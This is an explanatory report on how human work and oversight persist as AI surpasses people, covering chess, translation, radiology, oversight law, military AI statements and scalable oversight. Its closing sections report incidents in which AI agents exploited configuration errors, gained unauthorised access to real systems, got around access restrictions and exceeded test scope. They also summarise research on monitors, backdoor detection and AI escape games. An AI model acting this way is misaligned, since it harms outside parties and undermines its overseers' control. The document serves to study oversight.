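People might also learn to work with AI if they found out when they had been wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that most experiments lacked features that help people learn, such as telling them the outcome. Teams did somewhat better in the experiments that reported it, though the evidence is tentative. Krakowski and colleagues found that past success with chess engines predicted later success.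 Chess players learn the result of every game, whereas a radiologist who overrides an AI may never learn who was right.

### What people will pay for human-made work

Even if people rarely improve a stronger machine's output, buyers may still want a human to have made it. In surveys, most say they do. *Struggle Premium* (2026) reports that 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work than for AI-generated work, though they weren't spending money when they answered.

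Readers rated writing 6.2% lower on average when they learned that AI was involved, even when the text was identical. Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* reports this result from 16 experiments with 27,000 participants, run between March 2023 and June 2024. Presenting the AI as more human or as a collaborator did not reliably reduce the penalty.

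Lower ratings don't necessarily reduce what people will pay. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson gave 654 people a short story labelled as written by either a human or an AI. Readers who saw the AI label rated the story lower, but they spent as long reading it and were willing to pay as much money, and do as much work, to finish it.

In all of these label experiments, the work was equally good whoever had supposedly made it. But to keep people employed, a preference for human work has to survive when the machine's version is better. *Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested this with a small market in computer games. Human designers started from a plain game, such as falling blocks, and improved it by sending three rounds of instructions to an AI coding agent. For the AI-only version, a language model wrote a single set of ideas, which the same agent carried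 out without testing or revision.

Buyers then stated the most they would pay, up to a dollar, to play the new game instead of the plain one. The computer drew a random price, and they paid it only if it was below their maximum, so they had no reason to overstate or understate that amount. They offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for amateurs' games. The researchers also recruited 180 people with jobs in creative fields, including 51 from the video-game industry. Buyers offered less for this whole group's games than for the AI's, by 0.16 standard deviations.

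The AI's advantage changed little when buyers were told whether a human or an AI had designed each game. Across the experiments, it was 6.8 cents when buyers didn't know and 6.0 cents when they did. Conlon and Schwardmann accurately report that they found no evidence of a preference for human-made products, but the estimate is imprecise. Their figures imply a standard error of about 3 cents, so this information could have reduced the AI's advantage by up to about 7 cents, enough to eliminate it.

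The labels disclosed that the human designers had also used AI, so a buyer who dislikes anything made with AI would have had no reason to favour their work. The experiment is therefore a better test of whether buyers value human direction than of whether they value work made entirely by hand.

It is also one of the few direct tests of taste, and the designers misjudged how theirs compared with the AI's. Before seeing the AI's ideas, amateurs expected buyers to value its game 9 cents less than their own, and professionals expected a gap of 17 cents. Both groups changed their minds as soon as they read the AI's ideas. Mathematicians who expect to remain better at choosing problems could be right, but the designers' mistake is a reason to give that confidence little weight until someone tests it.

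Buyers can act on a preference for human work only if they can tell which work is human-made. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether each of 50 pictures was human-made. The median person was right 60% of the time. People were 22 percentage points more likely to call a picture human-made when it was their favourite, after allowing for differences between pictures and between respondents. Even among those most hostile to AI art, 47% chose an AI-generated favourite. Without reliable labels, people who mean to pay human artists will sometimes buy AI-generated work instead.

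The preference seems stronger when the buyer wants something that others can't have. In the print auction Imas describes, being the only copy added much more value to a human-made print than to an AI-generated one. In another of his experiments, people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for the same product after learning that some others would be excluded from buying it.

Chess audiences want to watch people play, while someone who buys a translation usually wants the text and can accept one from a machine. This difference would explain why a preference for humans protects grandmasters but does little for commercial translators, though nobody has tested this explanation across the six fields.

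### Why the remaining work gains or loses value

Cheaper output created work for radiologists but not for translators. Simple arithmetic shows how that can happen:

human hours = volume × share of jobs that use a person × human hours per job

Suppose machines cut the human time per job by 60% and the lower price triples the volume. If every job still needs a person, total human hours rise by 20% (3 × 1 × 0.4 = 1.2). If buyers use a person for only 30% of jobs, hours fall by 64% (3 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.36). Payment rules keep the share of jobs that use a person close to 100% for American scans, but that share can fall much further for translations.

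Growth in volume has limits too. Imas notes that about 40% of American workers worked in farming in 1900 and under 2% do today. Food became cheaper, but people can eat only a limited amount, so as each farmer produced much more, far fewer farmers were needed.

The share of jobs that use a person also depends on how easily a firm can separate the machine's task from the rest. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) models a job with two tasks, one of which AI can do. In a weak bundle, the firm can give that task to the AI and pay a person only for the other. In a strong bundle, splitting the tasks costs too much, so the worker stays in the job and AI makes them better at it.

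Princeton BCF, a finance research centre, gives radiology as an example of a strong bundle, a job whose tasks are hard to separate, because radiologists talk to patients, advise surgeons and decide hard cases as well as reading scans. The centre lists three things that can hold tasks together: people have to coordinate their actions, doing one task teaches something useful for another, or an employer can measure only the combined result.

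Radiologists who read scans from home all day have a much weaker bundle of tasks, and so do most translators. Hospital interpreters have a stronger one, because they translate and clear up misunderstandings in the same conversation.

The order of tasks also matters, so two jobs with the same number of tasks that AI can do may change by very different amounts. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) treats a job as a sequence of steps and lets AI run several neighbouring steps as one chain. Suppose AI can do five of a job's nine steps. Each of the five takes a person 10 minutes, and each handover to the AI takes 8 minutes of instructions and checking. If the five steps come in a row, one handover is enough and saves 42 minutes. If human steps separate them, the job needs five handovers, which save only 10 minutes in total, and the firm may decide not to use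 AI.

Gans and Goldfarb argue that forecasts that count how many of a job's tasks AI can do overstate job losses when the quality of one task affects the value of the others. Their model also implies that firms may adopt automation in sudden jumps even when machines improve smoothly, because automating one task changes how much firms gain from automating the next. A role that has been stable for ten years could then shrink quickly.

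Automation's effect on pay depends on which tasks it removes. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) compare two occupations that computers changed at the same time. Computers took over the simpler part of accounting clerks' work, such as recording transactions, and left the problem-solving. They took over the harder part of stock clerks' work, such as computing prices, and left the counting and shelving.

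| | 1980 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks employed | 1.62 million | 1.11 million |
| Their hourly pay, adjusted for inflation | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock clerks employed | 0.54 million | 1.48 million |
| Their hourly pay, adjusted for inflation | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Autor and Thompson explain this by the supply of workers. Pay rises when the remaining tasks are harder, because fewer people qualify, and falls when the tasks are easier, because more people can do the job. They found this pattern across 303 American occupations, measuring changes relative to the economy as a whole.

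Post-editing looks like the stock clerks' case, since it removes much of the writing skill from translation. The theory would then predict lower pay and more translators. Pay fell, but so did the number of translators in the US. The model assumes that workers in the occupation still have to do the remaining tasks, but many translation buyers stopped paying for those tasks at all.

Radiology fits the theory better, since pay rose while the number of radiologists per person barely changed. But image-reading software has taken over so little of radiologists' work that it can't be the main cause of the rise in pay.

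The benefits may also be uneven within a profession. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) describes how a firm can keep the top job and eliminate the less expert job that used to include the automated task. Chinese translation seems to be moving this way, with work for experienced specialists but little for beginners. The top job then looks safe only until the specialists retire, because nobody has trained to replace them.

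### Whether six famous fields are a fair sample

People remember Deep Blue and AlphaGo because the machines beat celebrated champions in public. Fields with celebrated champions are more likely than most to have fans, sponsors and governing bodies that want humans to continue. Three of the six cases are games, where a ban on machines makes sense because the point is to see who wins. The other three are a profession that grew, one that shrank and one in which machines took the lead only in 2026, and they are too few to establish a general pattern.

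Some less celebrated jobs did disappear. Telephone companies replaced most switchboard operators with automatic exchanges, and building owners replaced lift operators with buttons. Before electronic computers, observatories and engineering firms employed people, known as computers, to calculate by hand. That occupation is gone, but enthusiasts still hold a world cup in mental calculation. People can evidently keep competing at a skill after the paid work that used it has disappeared.

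The evidence on chess and Go also comes mostly from elite players, whose prize money is public, while the evidence on translation and radiology covers whole professions. Translation would look healthier if researchers had studied only the best-paid interpreters, and chess might look worse if they had considered the income of the 500th-ranked grandmaster.

Headcount can mislead in any of these fields, because a job title can survive after most of the original work has gone. The number of stock clerks nearly tripled while computers took over their most skilled tasks. Headcount can also fall while the remaining workers each do more demanding work. Gans points out that payroll records may barely change while workers' tasks change a lot. A radiologist who signs AI-drafted reports without altering them would still count as one radiologist. Detecting such changes requires records of how people spend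 their time and how often their decisions change the outcome.

Margondai and colleagues find a similar gap in the evidence. They argue from experiments that people's work should move towards specifying tasks and checking results, but acknowledge that this shift is barely visible in job data so far.

Finally, the cases have run for different lengths of time. Machines passed the best humans in chess almost thirty years ago, in Go ten years ago and in mathematics within the past year. In 2008, eleven years after Deep Blue's victory, freestyle chess tournaments still seemed to show that people could improve an engine's play. The correspondence finals of the 2020s give no clear sign that they still can. An observer in 2008 would have misjudged how long that contribution would last, and even less time has passed since machines overtook people in Go.

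Employment seems to depend more on whether buyers are allowed to use a machine alone, and find it good enough for the price, than on whether it beats the best human. The date on which machines became superior may therefore be the wrong starting point. Frey and Llanos-Paredes linked Google Translate to slower growth in translators' employment from 2010, when it was far worse than a professional. Chess professionals have kept their careers for decades despite engines they can't beat.

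A fairer test would follow every occupation that existed before a technology arrived. Autor and Thompson come close, since their 303 occupations cover civilian employment in the US. But matching job categories from 1980 with those from 2018 can hide the disappearance of an occupation within a broader group. Their data also mostly concern the computerisation of routine work, where employers had little reason to ask whether the machine was better than the best person at it.

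## Laws that require a human decision-maker

Most of the rules that preserved human work in the six fields had another purpose, such as keeping a contest fair or a patient safe. Lawmakers now also write rules specifically to keep people involved when AI could decide alone about jobs, loans, medical care or the use of force. Such a law can require a person to make the decision, supervise the system that makes it, or reconsider it when somebody objects.

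### What Article 14 of the EU's AI Act demands

The EU's AI Act requires supervision. Its oversight rules cover "high-risk" systems, which include software that ranks job applicants and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* tells the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers work for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable them to:

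1. understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults and unexpected behaviour
2. stay aware of automation bias
3. interpret the system's output correctly
4. decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
5. interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that halts it safely.

For a recruiter, the third item might mean knowing whether a score of 70 indicates a 70% chance of doing the job well or a rank above 70% of applicants. The fourth would let the recruiter interview someone the software had ranked last.

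Article 14 gives people the power to override decisions but doesn't generally require anyone to approve each one. It requires only that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since even very experienced radiologists followed wrong suggestions.

The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Before the deployer acts on a match, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must each confirm it separately. If each of them would accept 10% of false matches, and their errors were independent, only 1% would get past both. Two people looking at the same blurred photograph will let more through, because they tend to make the same mistakes. EU or national law can waive the two-person check as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where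 a false match can do the most harm.

*Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*, a compliance guide, notes that Article 26 also requires deployers to appoint overseers with competence, training and authority. For recruiting software, the guide recommends training the staff, letting them override any automatic rejection and recording all decisions.

None of these high-risk rules applies yet. They were due to start applying in August 2026, but an amendment that year, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to the European Parliament briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The rules were delayed partly because the European standards bodies had twice missed deadlines for the technical standards on how companies can comply. By October 2026 these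 bodies had published one standard, on quality management.

The amendment seems to have left Article 14's wording unchanged. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) says the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and the EU has only given itself more time. People who think the oversight rules are too weak could make the same complaint about the delay.

### Reconsidering decisions, and reserving refusals

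Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such decisions if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand that a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

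Because Article 22 covers only decisions made *solely* by automated means, a company can try to avoid it by adding a person who approves whatever the software recommends. EU data protection authorities say that the person's review must be more than a token gesture, and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The EU's Court of Justice partly closed this loophole in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it, even though the lender formally makes the decision.

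California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, which took effect in 2025, lets health insurers use AI to process and approve requests for treatment, but only a licensed physician or other qualified health professional may refuse, delay or reduce care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. That person must consider the patient's own history.

| | AI Act, Article 14 | GDPR, Article 22 | California law |
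|---|---|---|---|
| The human's job | Supervise the system | Reconsider its decision | Decide whether to refuse care |
| When the human acts | During use | After someone objects | Before the refusal |
| Applies from | December 2027 or August 2028 | 2018 | 2025 |

The GDPR's approach takes less human work because a person reviews only contested cases, but it doesn't protect people who don't know they can object or who give up. The California law protects them too, provided the doctor actually examines the request. The American rule on translating critical health documents is similar to California's, since a qualified person has to review the translation before the patient relies on it.

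### The case for requiring a person

One argument for these laws is that somebody must answer for a decision that can leave a person without a job or a home. As in radiology, this is a good reason to make a named person responsible for the system, but not necessarily to have a person approve every case. The head of an agency could answer for the choice of software, its rules and its errors.

Another argument is that people are owed a human judgment when the stakes are high, even if a machine would be equally accurate. A defendant may want the judge to understand what prison means. Better software weakens doubts about accuracy, but it doesn't weaken this argument. The argument is less convincing when the human would do worse than the machine, since someone wrongly refused asylum by a tired official may take little comfort in knowing that a human made the decision.

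The practical argument for these laws is that people need a way to get errors corrected. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which began in 2015, used tax records to look for welfare recipients who had under-reported their income. Its software spread each person's annual earnings evenly across the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then spent six months on benefits, would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including while on benefits. A caseworker with the payslips could have seen the mistake. The government claimed unlawful debts from more than 400,000 people.

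Robodebt also shows the limits of contesting decisions one at a time. From 2017, tribunal members ruled in individual cases that averaging didn't prove a debt, but the department neither appealed nor changed its method. The scheme continued until late 2019. A right to contest decisions needs a further rule that makes an agency check other cases for the same error.

### Questions of fact and questions of judgment

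In *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) suggests deciding which roles to reserve for humans by separating questions of fact from questions of judgment. Whether a tumour is cancerous is a question of fact, so patients should want the more accurate reading, whether it comes from a person or a machine. Schneier expects machines alone to overtake human-machine teams on such questions, as he says they did in chess. Immigration policy is a question of judgment because it depends on conflicting values.

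Many official decisions involve both a factual question and a value judgment. Suppose software estimates the probability that a benefit claim is fraudulent. That estimate is factual, but someone has to decide how sure the agency must be before it stops the payments. If cutting off an honest family is nine times as bad as paying a fraudster, the agency should act only when the probability is above 90%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. How much worse one mistake is than the other is a value judgment, and a legislature can make it once for all claims.

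Schneier's distinction therefore supports human control over the rules more clearly than it supports a human signature on each case. Schneier suggests a similar arrangement, in which people work out the rules and machines apply them and send back the hard cases. The machine would then have to identify the hard cases, which is difficult if it is as confident when wrong as when right.

Commenters on the essay disputed its line between facts and values. One pointed out that a society might reject self-driving cars even if they killed fewer people than human drivers, so a factual advantage doesn't settle whether to use a machine. Another asked whether the essay claims that humans judge values better or only that society should be cautious, and recalled that people once thought grandmaster chess was beyond machines. The claim about caution is easier to defend, because a public can reasonably want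 to choose its own immigration policy without showing that it chooses better than an AI would.

### The case against

Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues that most oversight rules rely on officials to notice and correct an algorithm's bad recommendations, which people rarely do. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green reviewed 41 policies and compared their assumptions with research on how people use algorithms. The research suggested that people are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong, so they follow some bad advice and reject some good advice. Explanations of the algorithm's output didn't reliably help.

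Green's second objection is that such rules can make faulty systems easier to adopt, because an agency can defend a system by pointing to the human who checks it, even if the check doesn't work. An expert quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* similarly warns that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea" and stop worrying about the AI.

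The anthropologist Madeleine Elish is more concerned about what happens to the overseer. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The overseer protects the technology instead, by taking the blame as the nearest human to a system they barely controlled. One example is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions they had rarely practised, and much of the public discussion blamed them for the crash.

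A later prosecution partly fits Elish's argument. In 2018, an Uber test car driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona. Federal investigators found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, but the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Investigators found that Vasquez had been looking at her phone and could have braked, so she had some control. But Uber had assigned her to watch a machine for rare failures, a task people do badly.

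Elish's argument is a serious problem for anyone who supports these laws mainly for accountability. A reviewer who has 30 seconds per case is easy to identify and punish, but the manager who set that time limit had more control over the result. Blame would more often fall on the people in control if the law also required organisations to record who chose the system, who set the workload and who could have stopped the system.

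### Proving that oversight works

Green would have governments check that human oversight works, rather than simply remove the human. An agency that wanted to use an algorithm would first have to justify using one for that decision at all, and give evidence that its planned oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. If the evidence were poor, the agency might have to redesign the oversight or give up the algorithm.

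The AI Act's requirements for human oversight are concrete enough to test by experiment. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes overseers who can interpret outputs correctly, decide when not to use them and override them when necessary. A checklist could confirm that an override button exists and that staff attended a course, but finding out whether they use the button well requires giving them cases with known answers, including some that the software got wrong.

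The experiment has to count wrong overrides as well as right ones, because an agency that reported only the errors caught could call review a success even when it lowered accuracy. For example, if software gets 95% of cases right, and reviewers correct 60% of its errors but also reverse 10% of its correct decisions, accuracy falls to 88.5%.

Reviewers may also be more careful in a test than during normal work. Airport security deals with this by inserting false images of weapons into the X-rays that screeners see during normal shifts. A benefits office could plant files with known errors among real ones, as long as it removed the planted files before anyone acted on them. If reviewers caught 60 of 100 planted errors, their true detection rate would probably lie between 50% and 70%, which is precise enough to reveal oversight that barely works. The office would have to repeat the test after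 each major software update, because the errors the software still makes may be harder to spot.

### What Trump and Xi said about military AI

Human control of military decisions has much weaker legal backing than human control of these civilian ones. The US and Chinese presidents have discussed it more than once, but what they put in writing is narrower than some public statements suggest.

| Date | Commitment or remark | Form |
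|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Official statements from both governments |
| September 2026 | A dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents | China's written list of agreed points |
| November 2026 | AI should always remain under human control | Xi's remark in China's written account |
| November 2026 | "Joint guardrails" are needed | Trump's remark to reporters |
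| November 2026 | Humans should always be involved in military decisions | US Treasury secretary's television interview |

The clearest commitment came in 2024. Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024) reports that after Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in Peru, the White House said both leaders had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's official summary made the same point, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. The commitment was a political statement with no means of verification.

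Donald Trump's meetings with Xi produced less in writing on this subject. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the results of the September summit, which don't include human control of weapons. After the two met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported Xi's view that the countries should work together to keep AI under human control. It attributes this view only to Xi and doesn't mention military decisions. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump spoke of joint guardrails without giving details. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that he rejected global regulation of AI on 19 November.

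The claim of a military agreement comes from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who described it on CNBC the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes several versions of his account. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no major operation should start without a human.

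These rules are very different. Read literally, the first would forbid defensive guns that navies have used for decades. These guns can fire at incoming missiles automatically, because a crew may have only seconds to react. The last would let a commander approve an operation once and leave AI to choose every target in it. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

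Thorbecke calls a ban on autonomous major military actions the lowest imaginable bar for cooperation. She puts more hope in each side's self-interest, since China's leaders have little reason to allow machines that could threaten the party's control. Self-interest may be enough to keep humans in charge of nuclear decisions, but it is less reassuring for conventional weapons, where a side that waits for human approval may fear losing to one that doesn't.

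### When a required human has real authority

A person whom the law requires to make a decision may actually make it or may only sign it. Of the conditions needed for a real decision, time is the easiest to check. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account and said the process sped up payment for routine tests. A doctor had signed off each rejection, but nobody can read a patient's history in 1.2 seconds. A law could set a maximum caseload or make organisations publish how long reviewers spend on each decision.

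Reviewers also need information that the machine didn't have, such as the payslips in the Robodebt example. This is why the GDPR's right to express one's point of view is valuable, as long as the reviewer can investigate what the person says.

Skill is harder to maintain, because a reviewer who always sees the software's answer first gets little practice at deciding alone. Organisations could have reviewers decide a random tenth of cases before seeing the software's output. That would keep them in practice and show how often they disagree with the software when it hasn't influenced them. It would also take time, which is one reason to expect employers to skip it unless the law requires it.

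Reviewers need protection when they refuse to follow the machine. Suppose an employer is five times as likely to punish a reviewer for wrongly overriding the software as for wrongly following it. A reviewer who wants to avoid punishment should then override only when at least 83% sure that the software is wrong. A reviewer who is between 50% and 83% sure would approve a decision they think is probably wrong. Training wouldn't fix this, because the reviewer has already spotted the likely error. The employer would have to judge both choices by the same standard, using the evidence the reviewer had at the time.

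## Human oversight of advanced AI systems

A reviewer needs time, information and skill to make a real decision, and all three are harder to get when the machine is much more capable than the reviewer. The people who supervise the most advanced AI systems are increasingly in this position, and most of them work for the companies that build those systems. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods meant to let people supervise AI whose work they can't fully check themselves.

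### What the six fields predict

The six fields suggest that step-by-step checking by a weaker human will become less common. A reviewer can improve a stronger machine's output only by telling its errors from its correct answers, which radiologists often failed to do. Each check also prevents less harm as the machine's error rate falls, and some translation buyers have stopped paying for human review.

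Other human work should last longer. Deciding what an AI system is for depends partly on values, so people may want to keep that decision even if a machine would make it well. People can look for a system's failures even when it is better than they are at the task, as the amateur who beat KataGo showed. The power to stop a system and the duty to answer for it resemble the roles that rules preserved in chess and radiology, so they should last where they are enforced.

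These predictions can be tested against current practice. The first would be wrong if developers still had people approve every action of their strongest systems. The power to stop a system would be of little use if nobody could exercise it in time.

### Experiments with weaker overseers

One proposed method is debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a weaker judge picks one. It relies on the hope that judging an argument is easier than finding the answer. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) tested this with people in both roles. Judges who couldn't read a story answered questions about it after hearing from debaters who could. They were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from a single expert, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

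In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), language models debated questions about a story that the human judges could not read. The judges reached 88% accuracy, up from 60% without a debate. But they could have understood the story if they had been given it, and they could rely on quotations that a program had verified. Someone judging a dispute about an advanced proof may be unable to follow the proof even with the full text.

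Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how the success of oversight depends on the gap in ability. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an adversary, and used the results to give each model two Elo ratings per game, one for each role. They then estimated how these ratings rise with general ability, as measured by the models' scores on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. The table gives the estimated chance that oversight succeeds when the adversary is 400 points ahead in general ability.

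| Game | The overseer's task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden opponent through discussion and votes | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep a fictional AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

Debate looks far better than the rest, but a judge choosing between two sides would be right half the time by guessing. More encouragingly, on one set of questions, stronger judges did better while stronger debaters gained no advantage, presumably because their opponents had improved too. This result depends on the debaters opposing each other, and Engels and colleagues warn that advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge.

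The coding result is less alarming than it looks. Stronger adversaries won more often because more of their planted flaws worked, not because they hid the flaws better. Many of the flaws would have been obvious to a person. But a real attack could be spread over many files, which would make it harder to find.

Engels and colleagues also analysed oversight in stages, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every stage has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each stage:

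*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

Adding stages narrows the ability gap at each stage but creates more chances to fail. Suppose the final system is 400 points ahead of the first overseer in general ability, and the task gives an overseer a 400-point advantage over an equally able adversary. Direct oversight then succeeds 50% of the time. With one model in between, each stage succeeds 76% of the time and the whole chain 58%. With three models in between, the chain succeeds 52% of the time. If the task gives the overseer no advantage, direct oversight succeeds 9% of the time and a two-stage chain 6%.

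Stages therefore help only when the task already favours the overseer, so the choice of task matters more than the length of the chain. The calculation also assumes that a model is trustworthy once it has passed a check. Every overseer in these games was a language model, so the percentages don't estimate how well people would do.

### How developers divide the work

OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk* on November 18, 2026, describing how it handles its strongest models during research, internal use and public release. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, gives a detailed account. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't yet trust alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) to prevent harm on its own. Once staff use a model for ordinary work, it can reach the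 internet, internal messages and source code, so alignment matters more.

| Work | Done by machines | Done by people |
|---|---|---|
| Checking actions | Monitor all use of frontier models in research and by staff | Investigate alerts |
| Stopping a model | Halt a research job automatically if it reaches the internet | Order other halts and decide when to resume |
| Looking for weaknesses | Teams of OpenAI's strongest models try to break out of isolation | Outside testers examine the most capable models before release |
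| Approving the next stage | Run automated attacks on the model | Conduct a safety review, under a board committee |
| Finding misuse after release | Search for suspicious patterns across accounts | Work with AI agents to review cases |

People have largely stopped checking each step in training, where the company says models take large numbers of actions without individual review. OpenAI put 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. If each agent took one action a minute and a person needed ten seconds to check an action, OpenAI would need nearly 1,700 people checking at once. The decline in checking fits the prediction, but there would have been too many actions to check individually even if people were good at it.

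Humans have kept less of the role of stopping a system than the other fields suggest. On September 20, an agent in training exploited a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. The job stopped about two and a half hours after that.

OpenAI now has a central control that stops a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. That speed helps little if people still need hours to decide to use the control. In two and a half hours, a team of 10,000 agents would do 25,000 hours of work, or nearly three years of non-stop work by one agent.

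Developers are therefore letting machines make urgent stops. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic describes a program that watches for attempts to escape a test environment. The program blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. People still make the slower decisions, such as whether to resume. After the September incident, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 while it found the cause and added two barriers.

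### Failures that people noticed late

Anthropic's disclosures show how much automated monitoring can miss. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, or got around restrictions on data and web access. Some cases involved US government agencies' websites. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, briefed the White House, and notified each agency.

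An earlier incident went unnoticed for about seven months. During a cybersecurity test in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real outside system. Its instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of about 141,000 transcripts found three similar incidents but missed this one. Staff discovered it in August while collecting transcripts to share with the evaluation group METR.

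Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. At five minutes each, the review would have taken a person about 380 working years. The need for the search, however, became clear because people were preparing material for an outside reviewer.

The larger search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is somewhat reassuring, but a search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Staff also knew about the four when they designed the search, which may have made them easier to find than unknown ones.

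Outside testers at the UK AI Security Institute found further problems when they asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. The institute had turned on internet access, and the model ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards, so ordinary users should see such behaviour much less often. The result still supports the prediction that people who look for failures remain useful, though machines now do much of the searching.

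Safeguards can also fail when the model is behaving as usual. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic took eleven months to notice a gap in one of its classifiers, which are programs that screen for dangerous content. People can't act on alerts they never receive, so someone also has to test the monitors.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic publishes regular reports on the risks from its models. In August 2026 it raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned models would cause a catastrophe from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that conclusion for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of its safeguards or training.

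That reason matters more than the overall rating because it weakens as models improve. The reviewers also said the evidence was far from adequate to rule out misalignment confidently, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public report made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

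Such a reviewer can catch mistakes that insiders miss. In May, METR (2026) examined an earlier report in which Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no", and that the survey was too small and too coarse to reveal much about the risk. METR still agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the model's release.

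METR had much more access in November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. If so, people set a threshold and then failed to recognise clearly when a model reached it.

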